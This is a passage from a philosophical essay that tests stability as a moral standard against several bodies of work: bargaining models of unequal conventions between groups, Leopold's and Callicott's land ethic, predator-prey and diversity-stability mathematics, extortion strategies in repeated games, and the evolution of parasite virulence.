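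Without groups, this process favours the equal split in the long run. With two groups, O'Connor reports, the agents reach the equal split most often but also regularly reach each of the unequal ones. Axtell and colleagues add that such expectations can last a long time even if they arose from purely random events and have "no a priori justification". Easterners of a later generation could therefore be getting three fish because of a week of bad luck among some of their great-grandparents.

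Someone might defend the bargain because the easterners accept it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly and then transferred them justly. O'Connor thinks the models count against such views, because free bargaining can leave a whole group with less for no good reason. A committed follower of Nozick could reply that the result is just even if it looks unfair. But the easterner's acceptance shows only that she prefers three fish to none. She would accept five just as readily, and her partner would agree to that if he expected her to insist on it.

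### When one side can afford to fail

So far both sides have had the same stake in reaching an agreement. In real bargains, one side can often walk away more easily. Game theorists represent this by giving each side its own disagreement point, the payoff it receives if bargaining fails. In studies of housework, for example, economists have used what each spouse could expect after a divorce as the disagreement point. That outcome is often worse for women because of lower wages and the cost of caring for children.

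A better fallback makes people slower to give in. Suppose a fisher's partners ask for either 5 or 7, and h is the share who ask for 7. If she has D fish to fall back on when bargaining fails, asking for 5 earns her 5(1 − h) + Dh on average, while asking for 3 always earns 3. She does better to give way only if

h > 2/(5 − D).

With nothing to fall back on, she gives way once more than 40 per cent of her partners are greedy. With a fallback of 2, she gives way only when more than 67 per cent are greedy, and with a fallback of 3 she never gains by giving way.

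O'Connor describes a model she developed with the philosopher Justin Bruner, in which one group has a higher disagreement point than the other. That group more often ends up with the larger share, and the greater its advantage in power, the more often this happens. Accidents of learning can still favour the weaker side. In a later model of hers, doing well in one bargain raises a group's disagreement point in later ones, and one group always ends up with a lasting advantage.

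Even a few powerful people can change the terms for everyone who shares their label. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, simulated two equal-sized groups, with 10 to 100 agents in all, and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. In the simplest case, one agent out of ten had a better fallback than the rest. The better her fallback, the more likely her whole group was to end up asking for the larger share. Agents in the other group learned to accommodate her and then treated the rest of her group the same way.

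In a variation closer to marriage, agents dealt with random partners for 100 rounds and then settled permanently into pairs. They could demand 4, 5 or 6. When the powerful members of one group had a fallback of 4.5, 90 per cent of them ended up demanding the larger share. So did 31 per cent of the group's other members, about twice as many as when nobody was powerful. When agents paired off at the start, only the powerful gained. The group advantage therefore depends on agents applying what they learn from one partner to the next.

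LaCroix and O'Connor suggest that this may explain why women who earn as much as their husbands, or more, still tend to do more of the housework. They also discuss Viola Desmond, a prominent member of Nova Scotia's Black community whose money and standing did not protect her from a convention about her group. In 1946 she sat in a section of a theatre that unofficially admitted only white people. The theatre had her removed by force, and a court convicted her of failing to pay theatre tax.

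Unlike the helpless creatures in Hume's example, the weaker side in these models can refuse, and both sides lose something if it does. The weaker side still gets less because it would lose more.

### When one side is small

A group can also end up with a worse bargain just because it is a minority, as Bruner discovered. O'Connor (2017) builds on this result in *The Cultural Red King Effect*. The name comes from biology. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, species that evolve quickly have an advantage, but in some partnerships between species the slower one does better, which biologists call the Red King effect. O'Connor compares it to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

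Suppose 10 of 100 people on the river are easterners and everyone meets at random. About 91 per cent of an easterner's meetings are with westerners, while about 10 per cent of a westerner's are with easterners. Easterners therefore learn how to handle westerners about nine times as fast as westerners learn how to handle them. If asking for little is safest at first, easterners will learn to do so before most westerners have learned anything about them, and the westerners can then take advantage.

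The size and direction of the effect depend on the model's assumptions. O'Connor simulated the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7 among 20 agents, 18 of them in the majority. The majority ended up with the larger share in about 20 per cent of runs. She then made some agents suspicious, so that they demanded 7 the first time they met someone from the other group. As this suspicion became more common, the figure rose to about 85 per cent. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, being in the minority became a slight advantage, though most runs reached the equal split. When O'Connor made the agents cautious about risk, the minority was again at a disadvantage. People who have little are often more cautious, so a poor minority is probably more exposed to the effect than a rich one.

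*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) tested the effect with 112 people in 14 sessions. Each session had a majority of six players and a minority of two. In each of 100 rounds, each minority member played against someone from the majority, so majority members played only 33 rounds on average. Players could ask for 4 or 6 out of 10 and earned real money. They did not know that there were groups, so prejudice could not affect the result.

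In the first 20 rounds the two groups asked for 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the minority did so 69 per cent of the time and the majority 50 per cent (p = 0.04). The sessions varied widely. In one, the minority always asked for 4 and the majority hardly ever did, while in another the minority asked for 4 only 30 per cent of the time and the majority 71 per cent. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, because 14 sessions are too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

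They had also removed the option of asking for 5, since people in laboratories are strongly drawn to equal shares. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about who loses when the terms have to be unequal. It can't show how often people would choose unequal terms if they could share equally.

### Is equality the likelier outcome?

A defender of Binmore can object that these models are too simple to support any conclusion about real societies. Their agents have no laws or religion, can't organise, and can't extort the same partner over repeated dealings. The models also leave out most of the coercion behind actual inequality. O'Connor compares her results with *The Racial Contract* (1997), in which the philosopher Charles Mills described an agreement among white people to exclude and exploit everyone else. She acknowledges that models of free bargaining do not capture conquest and enslavement.

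The results also depend on how people learn. Bruner's minority effect disappears if the same fraction of each group adjusts its behaviour in every period, because neither group then learns faster than the other. Unequal terms also cannot last if people can freely change groups, since easterners would adopt the western accent. But Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequity and Inequality in the Emergence of Conventions*, studied bargains in which partners first decide how much work to contribute. They found that inequitable conventions were much more likely to emerge than equitable ones, even though both were stable.

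We therefore cannot infer from the models how often real groups reach unequal terms, and O'Connor's claim that we should normally expect unfairness goes somewhat beyond what they support. But to establish that stability and efficiency don't pick out equality, Binmore's critics need only show that an unequal bargain can be both stable and efficient. The arithmetic of the ten fish shows this, however rarely groups reach such a bargain.

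A defender could still propose that the right bargain is the one that wins over a very long time. If agents occasionally make mistakes, a run of mistakes will eventually push any population out of its current convention. We can then ask where the population would spend nearly all its time if mistakes were very rare. H. Peyton Young, one of the economists behind the memory model, proved that for two groups the answer is a division that Nash had proposed on other grounds. Write u₁ and u₂ for the two sides' shares and d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement points. Nash's division is the one that makes

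(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible. If both sides have nothing to fall back on, an equal split of the ten fish gives 5 × 5 = 25, which is the maximum, so equality wins in the long run. If the westerners can fall back on 4 fish and the easterners on none, the equal split gives (5 − 4) × 5 = 5, while a split of 7 and 3 gives (7 − 4) × 3 = 9, which is now the maximum.

A standard based on stability probably supports equal terms only between groups of equal power. Otherwise, it would give more to whichever group can more easily walk away. A landlord with full barns can wait longer than a tenant with hungry children, so the standard would entitle the landlord to more of the harvest.

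### What these models explain about morality

Volkov holds that evolutionary models deal only with morality in the empirical sense, not with how people ought to live. The models are meant to explain how people came to care about fairness, which leaves open whether people should care about it.

Some critics doubt that the models manage even this. According to Volkov, Justin D'Arms objected in 2000 that Skyrms had explained a pattern of behaviour but not what makes it moral. If people ask for 5 only because asking for 7 gets them nothing, they need only notice the lost fish, not feel guilty about greed. J. McKenzie Alexander, who builds such models himself, argued in 2007 that they can show why people act as if they were punishing cheats, but not why people really punish. Volkov illustrates the worry with a world in which people behave as we do, but by following rules for success that they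 recite each morning, such as "stop sharing if others do better without it".

Volkov replies by adopting an account of morality on which moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions such as anger and guilt. He treats an emotion as a disposition, so anger is whatever makes someone who sees bad conduct more likely to punish it. In his demonstration, 200 agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some respond only to ordinary payoffs, while others also suffer when a partner cheats them and may give up some of their own payoff to punish the cheat. Under some settings, agents capable of this anger survive even though they cheat too. Volkov counts a population of only such agents as moral, including the cheats, because they have the right kind of motive.

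He calls his own model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger, and concedes that no simulation can capture what anger feels like. But he needs only one workable example to refute the claim that such models can never represent a moral motive, and his example makes that claim doubtful. It also shows that "moral" in this sense is very different from "right", since a population can be fully moral while its members cheat one another.

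If emotions do evolve along with conventions, they will sometimes support unfair ones. A westerner might be ashamed to ask a neighbour for 7 fish but feel nothing when he asks an easterner for the same number. He might even be angry with an easterner who asked for 5. The people who removed Desmond from the theatre may have been sincerely indignant. If stable conventions explain moral feelings, they explain their indignation as well as hers, so we can't use that explanation to decide whose was justified.

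### Leaving together

An easterner gains nothing by asking for 5 alone, but the easterners could do better by acting together. Suppose that a share x of the easterners start asking for 5 while the rest go on asking for 3. A westerner who asks for 7 now averages 7(1 − x), while one who asks for 5 always gets 5. Westerners do better to ask for 5 once

7(1 − x) < 5, or x > 2/7.

If just under a third of the easterners hold out for long enough, self-interest will lead the westerners to equal terms.

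But an easterner who holds out for 5 loses 3 fish at every meeting with a westerner who still asks for 7, and gains only 2 per meeting once the terms are equal. If she goes through ten such meetings before the westerners give in, she needs fifteen meetings on equal terms to recover her losses. An easterner who keeps asking for 3 loses nothing while the others hold out, and can ask for 5 as soon as they have won. Each easterner therefore has a selfish reason to let others hold out.

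O'Connor concludes that moral education and training against bias may achieve little on their own, because people who keep to an unfair bargain are often responding sensibly to what others do. She expects more from collective action, places where disadvantaged people can meet and coordinate, and redistributing wealth. The fish example shows why wealth matters. If a strike fund gave each rebel 2 fish whenever bargaining failed, she would lose only 1 fish per failed meeting, and after ten failures she could recover her losses in five meetings.

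The westerners can make the same calculation. They might forbid the easterners to hold meetings, or confiscate the strike fund, which would make the unequal bargain harder to overturn. A ban on meetings would give the easterners a second complaint, in addition to having too few fish. But a view that measures rightness by stability implies that the ban would make the bargain more defensible.

O'Connor also warns that reform is unlikely to be permanent. Unequal conventions can arise wherever people recognise social categories, treat members of different categories differently and learn to do what benefits themselves, and she expects most societies to meet these conditions. Fair terms would then need continual upkeep. This doesn't prove, as a critic might claim, that equality is too unstable to be worth aiming at. Dykes also need continual repair, and people who live below sea level still have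 good reason to maintain them. Levy's constraint requires only that people could keep an arrangement going, and they may be able to do that by repairing it.

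## Predation and the stability of ecosystems

In the fish-sharing models, even the losing side gets something and can refuse the deal, whereas a hare gets nothing from the fox that eats it and cannot refuse. Yet under one of the best-known principles in environmental ethics, whether conduct is right appears to depend on the stability of communities whose members eat one another.

The principle comes from the American forester and hunter Aldo Leopold. In his 1949 essay "The Land Ethic", he called conduct right if it tends to protect the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong if it tends to do the reverse. The biotic community consists of soils, waters, plants and animals, with human beings as ordinary members. Taken literally, the principle favours the persistence of one very large object, although integrity and beauty count alongside stability.

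### An animal's worth to the whole

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued in his 1980 essay *Animal Liberation* that the good of the biotic community is the ultimate measure of right and wrong, and that an individual's worth depends on its relation to that whole. On this view, people may have a duty to shoot white-tailed deer where a growing herd is damaging the local environment, while the lynx deserves special care because it is rare. Honeybees have a stronger claim to moral attention than rabbits, which are more sensitive but plentiful and less important to the ecosystem.

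Callicott supports this by comparing the community to a body. Hard exercise strains some parts and shortens the lives of some cells, but it is good for the person, whose interests are not the sum of the cells' interests. The comparison works less well for ecosystems, because a person feels things and her cells do not, while in a forest it is the deer and the lynx that feel things. The reason for putting a person before her cells therefore seems to favour the animals over the forest.

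Callicott applied the same standard to people. He suggested that humans, as omnivores, should perhaps be about twice as numerous as bears, and he called the population at the time, over four billion, a disaster for the biotic community. The world has roughly a million bears, so his ratio would leave a few million people.

### Exterminating pests to train them

Persistence ethics has a companion view that its proponents call ecological ethics. Its goal is long-run stability, and it ranks a system's stability and diversity above the welfare of the creatures in it. Supporters also defend it as merciful because they think well-adapted creatures suffer very little once a system is in equilibrium. On this view, a householder may wipe out an ant colony with a clear conscience, because the killing trains ants as a group to live alongside people and sparing this generation would cause later ones more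 pain.

Parents sometimes refuse a child sweets to protect her teeth, and the child who goes without is the one who benefits. But a dead colony can't learn anything, and any benefit goes to the descendants of other colonies, so the argument treats one ant as a replacement for another.

Killing pests may also select for the wrong behavior. After pest controllers began to bait poison with glucose, some populations of German cockroach evolved a distaste for glucose, so they avoided the bait but still came into kitchens. A householder can also keep ants out without killing them by sealing the crack under the door.

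If extermination prevented more suffering than it caused, that would be a reason in its favour, but one based on suffering, not stability. Without that condition, the argument excuses far too much. For example, the people who invaded the Chatham Islands in 1835 could have claimed that they were training peaceful peoples to defend themselves.

### What a steady state consists of

Supporters of ecological ethics admit that some equilibria, such as the boom and bust of foxes and hares, are nasty, but they set these aside as a complication. In a simple model, foxes keep killing hares even after the boom and bust stops.

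Write N for the number of hares and P for the number of foxes. Let r be the rate at which hares multiply when they are few, and K the number of hares the land can feed. Foxes catch aNP hares a year, each hare eaten adds b foxes, and a fraction m of the foxes die each year. Then

- yearly change in hares = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP
- yearly change in foxes = baNP − mP.

In a steady state with both species present, both changes are zero. The first line then gives

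aNP = rN(1 − N/K).

The left side is the number of hares that foxes kill, and the right side is the number by which the hare population would otherwise grow, so foxes kill exactly the surplus.

Suppose r = 0.5, K = 1,000, a = 0.01, b = 0.05 and m = 0.2. The populations settle at 400 hares and 30 foxes, and the foxes kill 120 hares every year. After a disturbance, such as a hard winter, the numbers swing up and down, but the swings shrink by about a tenth each year. They shrink because the hares' food is limited. In the original 1920s model by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, prey could multiply without limit, and the two populations cycled for ever.

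Making life easier for the hares does not help them much. If the land could feed 2,000 hares instead of 1,000, there would still be 400 hares in the steady state, because the extra food would end up supporting more foxes. There would be 40 foxes, and they would kill 160 hares a year.

None of this implies that we should get rid of foxes. Without them, the hares would increase to 1,000, and hunger and disease might kill the surplus instead. In *Re-examining the Darwinian Basis for Aldo Leopold's Land Ethic*, the philosopher Roberta Millstein mentions a report that Leopold presented in the 1940s on large deer herds that overgrazed and starved where no predators kept their numbers down. Someone who cares about deer might therefore want wolves back.

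But 1,000 hares without foxes is also a stable state, as long as no foxes arrive, so stability gives no reason to prefer one state over the other. It also gives no reason to prefer one way of keeping numbers steady over another. On Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland and Virginia, the US National Park Service has used a contraceptive vaccine since the 1990s to limit a herd of wild horses. Shooting the surplus could hold the herd at the same size. Contraception may be impractical for deer spread over a whole US state, but where both methods work, the obvious reason to prefer it is one that a standard of stability leaves out, which is that it spares the animals.

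### The young that die

Foxes account for only some of the deaths in nature. In a population that stays the same size, each pair of parents leaves an average of two offspring that breed. If a pair produces F young in a lifetime, the other F − 2 die before breeding or live without breeding.

A pair of blue tits that raises ten chicks a year for two years has 20 young, of which about 18 fail. A female frog that lays 1,500 eggs a year for three years has 4,500, and about 4,498 fail. Many of the frog's young die as eggs or very young tadpoles and may feel nothing. But even if only one in a hundred lives long enough to suffer, that is 45 animals for every two that replace their parents.

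Better adaptation doesn't change these figures unless it changes how many young a pair produces. Suppose a new trait makes tadpoles twice as good at escaping newts. Frogs with the trait leave more descendants, so the trait spreads and the population grows. Eventually food runs short or other causes of death increase, the average returns to two survivors per pair, and about as many of each pair's young die as before.

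Adaptation may still make an animal's life better while it lasts. A seal in cold water suffers less than a person would. But natural selection also produced pain, which persists because it is useful. Callicott points out that a mammal unable to feel pain would have a lethal defect in its nervous system. He also thinks that farm and laboratory animals suffer no more than wild ones do from predation, disease, starvation and cold. These remarks make it hard to believe that well-adapted creatures suffer very little.

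Callicott was not troubled by this. He regarded pain mainly as information, and compared people who want to eliminate it to a tyrant who executes messengers for bringing bad news. If nature as a whole is good, he wrote, then "pain and death are also good". This does not follow, since a good whole can have bad parts, just as a good novel can have a dull chapter. The information is also often useless. A hare about to die from a fox's bite learns nothing from the pain that it can act on.

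How much wild animals suffer remains uncertain. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued from an evolutionary model that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, partly because so many young animals die. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in the model and concluded that, once corrected, it doesn't show which is greater. The claim that equilibrium minimizes suffering is no better supported, since an equilibrium determines how many animals die but is compatible with almost any level of suffering.

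### Does diversity bring stability?

Ecological ethics also assumes that diverse systems are generally more stable, as many ecologists thought in the 1950s. Charles Elton, whose work influenced Leopold, argued that simple communities, such as fields of a single crop, have more pest outbreaks.

Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, examined the idea mathematically in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972). He imagined n species, each of which would return to its usual numbers at a standard rate if the others had no effect on it. A share C of the possible links between species exist. Their effects are random, helpful or harmful, with a typical strength s relative to that standard rate. May found that a large community of this kind is almost certain to be stable if

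s√(nC) < 1,

and almost certain to be unstable if the figure is above 1. With C = 0.1 and s = 0.2, a community of 100 species gives 0.63 and is stable, while one of 400 gives 1.26 and is not. The limit is 250 species. A community of 400 could still be stable if its links were fewer or weaker. Halving C to 0.05, for example, gives 0.89.

Real communities are not random, so May's result does not show that rainforests are about to collapse, but it does show that diversity alone does not produce stability. Ecologists have since looked for what does. In 2012 Stefano Allesina and Si Tang extended May's criterion to communities in which every link joins a predator to its prey, so that one gains and the other loses. If the strengths of the links follow a normal distribution, May's figure is multiplied by about 0.36, which lowers it from 1.26 to 0.46 for the community of 400 species. Links of mutual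 benefit, by contrast, make a community less stable. Realistic food webs are less stable than the random one Allesina and Tang studied, but their result is still awkward for anyone who takes stability as the measure of right, because that measure would favour predation over mutual benefit.

Field experiments provide more evidence that diversity brings stability, though of a different kind. In Minnesota, David Tilman and his colleagues planted prairie plots with different numbers of species and followed them for a decade. In 2006 they reported that total plant growth varied less from year to year in the more diverse plots. Individual species varied more in those plots, but a bad year for one was often a better year for another. Whether diversity brings stability therefore depends on whether we want total growth or individual species to be stable.

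In 1980 Callicott wrote only that if diversity contributes to stability, members of rare species have a claim to special consideration. In *Reply*, Callicott (1990) called the diversity–stability hypothesis "a theoretical pariah in ecology" and said that his ethics did not depend on it. This was wise, because rare species often contribute little to stability. By 1941 only about twenty whooping cranes were left, and the wetlands of North America had not collapsed as a result, so anyone who thinks the cranes were worth saving needs a reason other than stability.

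### The charge of environmental fascism

The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan objected in 1983 that Leopold's maxim would allow us to sacrifice individuals for the greater good of the biotic community. He called this "environmental fascism". A year later, William Aiken said that the land ethic would make it our duty to eliminate 90 per cent of our own species.

In a later chapter, *The land ethic*, Callicott replies that Leopold meant to add to existing morality, not replace it. Just as a person who becomes a citizen of a republic still has duties to her parents, a member of the biotic community still has to respect human rights. Callicott ranks conflicting duties by two principles. Duties from older and closer communities take priority over those from newer and more distant ones, but stronger interests can reverse this order.

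Callicott's main example is a vote on whether to restrict logging in the forests of the Pacific Northwest to save the spotted owl. Closeness favours the loggers because they are fellow human beings. But they stand to lose jobs, for which others can compensate them, whereas the owl faces extinction and the old forest faces destruction. He therefore says that one should vote for the restrictions. If saving the trees meant killing thousands of loggers, he would put the loggers first.

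This answers Aiken, but the ranking depends on how close people are to one another and how much each party stands to lose, not on stability. It is also unclear what a forest stands to lose, since Callicott said in 1990 that biological communities do not have interests. He now uses the term "for lack of a better word", so the comparison between the loggers and the forest has no clear basis.

The persistence of a collective returns in another of Callicott's examples, taken from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young Frenchman must choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his mother, who would be in despair without him. Callicott says he should go because the existence of France is at stake. But one recruit would hardly affect whether France survives, and his leaving would greatly affect his mother. The case for going is stronger if it appeals to what Nazi rule was doing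 to people. Callicott accepts this kind of reason when he says that the son should stay if his mother is Jewish and would die in a camp without his help.

The ranking also gives deer little protection. Callicott says the integrity and stability of the biotic community depend on death as well as life, so killing one of its non-human members is not wrong in itself. People are exempt from the maxim because they belong to older human communities that protect them. Regan's objection therefore still applies to animals, which have no such communities to protect them from us.

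### From stability to normal change

Callicott also revised the maxim. Leopold wrote when ecologists tended to think of nature as close to a fixed balance, but many now emphasise continual change, including fires and storms. In Callicott's new version, conduct is right if any disturbance it causes in nature generally stays within "normal spatial and temporal scales". For example, species have always died out, but people are now causing extinctions far faster than normal.

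Abnormally fast change is often a warning sign, since animals and plants may have no time to adjust, but it is a poor measure of right and wrong. From the late 1970s, European governments distributed baits containing rabies vaccine, first in Switzerland and then across much of the continent, and eliminated the disease from foxes in most of western Europe. Nothing in the foxes' past resembled this change in speed or extent, and it allowed their numbers to rise. It also spared many foxes and some people a terrible death. A single murder, by contrast, disturbs the biotic community on a normal scale. Callicott can condemn the murder by appealing to human ethics, but then the reason it is wrong has nothing to do with what has been normal in nature.

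### Other readings of Leopold

Leopold may not have meant the maxim as a complete test. Budolfson (2014), in *Why the Standard Interpretation of Aldo Leopold's Land Ethic is Mistaken*, points out that in the sentence before it, Leopold tells readers to consider what is economically expedient as well as what is ethically and aesthetically right. Budolfson reads him as balancing several values, with basic human needs near the top. In a letter written a month before he died, Leopold said that he was "deeply disturbed" by conflicting needs and did not know how to resolve them, which suggests that he did not think stability settled every question. On this reading, stability is a good to weigh against others, which is one of the roles Levy allows it.

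Millstein (2024), in *The Land Is Our Community*, also denies that two sentences sum up Leopold's ethics. Leopold published more than five hundred pieces, and in the essay that contains those sentences he also called for respect for the members of the community as well as for the community itself. She thinks Regan made his charge too quickly, based on the maxim alone.

Millstein argues that Leopold used "stability" to mean something close to what he called land health, the land's capacity to renew itself. Healthy land keeps nutrients circulating from soil to plants to animals and back, so it can go on supporting many kinds of life. Leopold thought long food chains help by keeping nutrients in living bodies and out of the soil, where wind and water can carry them off. He did not think diversity and health always went together, since north-western Europe had lost many species and still had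 fertile farmland.

This makes much better sense of "stability" than a fixed balance does, and it explains why a farmer should not let topsoil wash into the sea. But it does not remove the difficulty about predation. In a long food chain, animals eat animals that have eaten other animals, and nutrients can circulate just as well whether the animals die quickly or slowly. Respect for individuals might count against the slow deaths, but Millstein acknowledges that it can conflict with respect for the community, and she proposes to address both as far as each case allows. Land health cannot by itself determine how much weight the individuals should get.

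Her account of the obligation itself starts from interdependence, not stability. As she reconstructs Leopold's argument, people accept moral limits on how they treat one another because they depend on one another. They also depend on other species, soils and waters, and their actions affect these, so they should accept limits on how they treat them too. Predators and prey are interdependent in this sense because each affects the other's numbers.

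Interdependence does create some responsibilities, since a farmer upstream can ruin the land of a farmer downstream. But what one party owes another depends on more than how they affect each other, and interdependence is probably not why moral limits exist. Clare does not depend on Tom at all, and she still may not take his money. Slaveholders depended heavily on the people they enslaved, and that did not make the relationship acceptable.

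Millstein also holds that land communities have value of their own, apart from their usefulness to people. A case described by the philosopher Richard Routley in 1973 supports a view like this. The last man on earth, knowing that nobody will come after him, destroys every living thing he can reach. Many people think he acts wrongly, even if he destroys only plants that feel nothing. If they are right, a forest can matter for its own sake. But its value need not come from its stability, because cutting it down for no reason would seem just as wrong if a lava flow were going to bury it the following year.

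## Whether exploitation dies out in the long run

A defender of persistence can accept every example so far and still hope that the conflict between lasting and behaving decently is temporary. On this view, exploitation defeats itself because its victims revolt or die and cheats run out of partners. In the long run, whatever lasts would also be decent, so a standard of persistence would give acceptable answers, though for an odd reason. This is a factual claim, and game theory, the study of parasites and the history of slavery provide evidence about it.

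### Extortion in repeated games

When two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times, each can respond to the other's earlier moves. For decades, the results seemed to favor cooperation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the game around 1980, and the winning program was tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player claim an unfair share whatever the other does. Write P for the payoff when both defect. An extortion strategy enforces

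(own payoff − P) = k × (other's payoff − P),

where k is greater than 1. The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always k times her partner's gain.

With the payoffs from earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 when only one defects), one strategy that enforces k = 3 is to cooperate

- 11 times in 13 after both cooperated
- half the time after only the partner defected
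- 7 times in 26 after only she defected
- never after both defected.

Suppose her partner always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which she does. In the long run

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), so c = 7/11.

She averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, while he averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, or about 1.91. Her gain over mutual defection is 2.73 and his is 0.91, a third as much. He can punish her by defecting, but that lowers his own score too, and 1.91 is the most he can get. If he adjusts his conduct only to raise his own score, he will probably end up cooperating every time. Remembering more of the past doesn't help him. The only limit on how high she can set k is that a very high k would leave him almost no reason to cooperate.

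He can also refuse to cooperate in the hope that she will relent. Mutual defection lowers his payoff by 0.91 a round and hers by 2.73, so she has more to lose. But refusal is pointless if she can't or won't change. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computers. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the games were long enough and people knew they faced a machine.

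### One population or two

In a large population where anyone may meet anyone, extortioners do badly because they meet each other. If x and y are the payoffs of two extortioners with the same k, then

x − P = k(y − P) and y − P = k(x − P), so x − P = k²(x − P).

Since k² is greater than 1, this can hold only if x and y both equal P. In the example, extortioners get 1 from each other, while someone who always cooperates gets 1.91 from them, so cooperators can spread among extortioners.

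Cooperators don't drive extortion out completely, because an extortioner among them gets 3.73 points, while they get 3 from each other. The two types do equally well when 4/9 of the population are extortioners. But everyone then averages about 2.5 points, and a newcomer who always defects would average 3.2, so this mixture does not last.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations whose members copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. Populations that began with extortion moved towards what they call generous strategies, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly. A generous player either shares the full payoff of mutual cooperation or ends up with less than her partner, but generous players do well overall because they score well against each other. When players could try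 any strategy based on the previous round, populations spent over a hundred times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

This is good evidence for the defender and against the gloomier claim that selection always rewards exploitation. Very small populations are the exception. In a group of two, an extortioner never meets another extortioner and only needs to outscore its one rival.

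An extortioner also does not have to play against her own kind if the players come from two separate populations. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, mention buyers and sellers, and rulers and subjects, as possible examples. Their simulation has 40 hosts, each with 20 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host). When both sides adapted at the same speed, both ended up always defecting. When the symbionts adapted 200 times as fast, the hosts came to extort them and gained more than ten times as much as the symbionts did.

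The slow side wins because a ruler who extorts is tempted to go further. Once subjects always cooperate, the ruler gains most in the short run by giving them nothing, but then they stop cooperating and both sides lose. A ruling class that is slow to change avoids this mistake. As with the unequal conventions between the two river banks, the unfair terms can last because people belong to different groups. The real forms of exploitation that trouble us most, such as slavery and caste, usually divide people in this way, so the encouraging result for a single population may not apply to them.

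### Which moral systems are stable

Reputation might protect people where direct retaliation can't, since someone who mistreats one person may lose the help of others. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) model this in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, where each person is in good or bad standing. A moral system combines one of 16 rules about when to cooperate with one of 65,536 rules about whom to judge good, which makes 1,048,576 systems. They tested each system against rare people who act differently, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other kinds of game.

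A cluster of 1,024 systems were highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with others in good standing and refuse those in bad standing, and observers judge people by the same rule they act on themselves. When observers make very few mistakes, 256 of these systems are stable in every game of the kinds studied. These 256 require people in bad standing to make amends by cooperating with everyone.

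Much of this is attractive, since hypocrisy undermines cooperation in the model and people can recover from disgrace. But under the same systems, people lose good standing for showing mercy. If an observer wrongly puts a woman in bad standing, her neighbours must refuse to cooperate with her next time they meet, and a neighbour in good standing who cooperates anyway loses his own. In another system from the cluster, people in bad standing regain good standing by defecting against everybody. Peña and colleagues compare this to an honour culture, in which people answer an insult with aggression. This system is stable in two of the three kinds of game and in part of the third.

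In this model, "good" marks the people who qualify for cooperation. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout a system would change nobody's behavior. The model also assumes one large population in which people meet at random, face the same payoffs and agree on everyone's reputation. It includes no subject class and nobody too weak to take part, so we can't use it to determine whether reputation would protect such people.

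### Do parasites become partners?

Proponents of persistence ethics also claim that parasites and their hosts become partners over the long term. Many biologists once believed something similar, reasoning that a parasite that kills its host destroys its own home. But natural selection favours the parasite that infects the most new hosts, and a parasite may have to harm its host to spread. Roy Anderson and Robert May described this trade-off in the early 1980s.

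A simple version shows how it works. Let v be the rate at which the infection kills hosts, and m the rate at which infections end in other ways, such as recovery. An infection then lasts 1/(m + v) days on average. Suppose that more harmful strains spread faster, but with diminishing returns, so that an infected animal infects √v others a day. Each case then produces

R = √v/(m + v)

new cases. With m = 0.04 a day, the results are as follows:

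| v (per day) | Infected hosts that the infection kills | New cases per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.16 | 80% | 2.0 |

The most successful strain here kills half its hosts. If harm did nothing to help a parasite spread, the mildest strain would win.

The best-known record of this kind of evolution comes from Australia, where scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control European rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected later strains and tested them on laboratory rabbits, which had no inherited resistance. Just over half of the strains from 1952 to 1955 killed between 70 and 95 per cent of these rabbits, and about two-thirds of those from the late 1970s still did. The deadliest strains killed rabbits so quickly that mosquitoes had little time to pick up the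 virus, while rabbits with the mildest strains recovered quickly or carried too little virus in their skin for mosquitoes to spread it well.

Wild rabbits also evolved resistance. At one site, the share of them that a test strain killed fell from about 90 per cent to about 25 per cent after seven outbreaks. The virus then changed again. In 2017 Peter Kerr and his colleagues reported that some strains from the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits in a new way, by causing their immune systems to collapse.

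The first few years therefore fit the claim that parasites grow milder, but the virus did not begin to benefit the rabbits. Much of the improvement came from the deaths of rabbits that lacked resistance, so the adjustment itself harmed the rabbits.

Parasites can become harmless or even useful when they depend on their host's offspring to survive. In 1991 James Bull and his colleagues experimented with a virus that infects bacteria. When the virus could pass only from a parent cell to its daughters, less harmful forms took over.

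Slaveholders' incentives varied in a similar way. While the Atlantic trade supplied new captives, many Caribbean planters found it cheaper to work people to death and replace them than to raise children. After Britain banned the trade, British planters had more reason to keep enslaved women and infants alive. In the United States, births had long outnumbered deaths among enslaved people, and nearly four million were living in slavery by 1860. Their owners fought to keep them enslaved because they had a strong interest in their survival.

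### What abolition cost Britain

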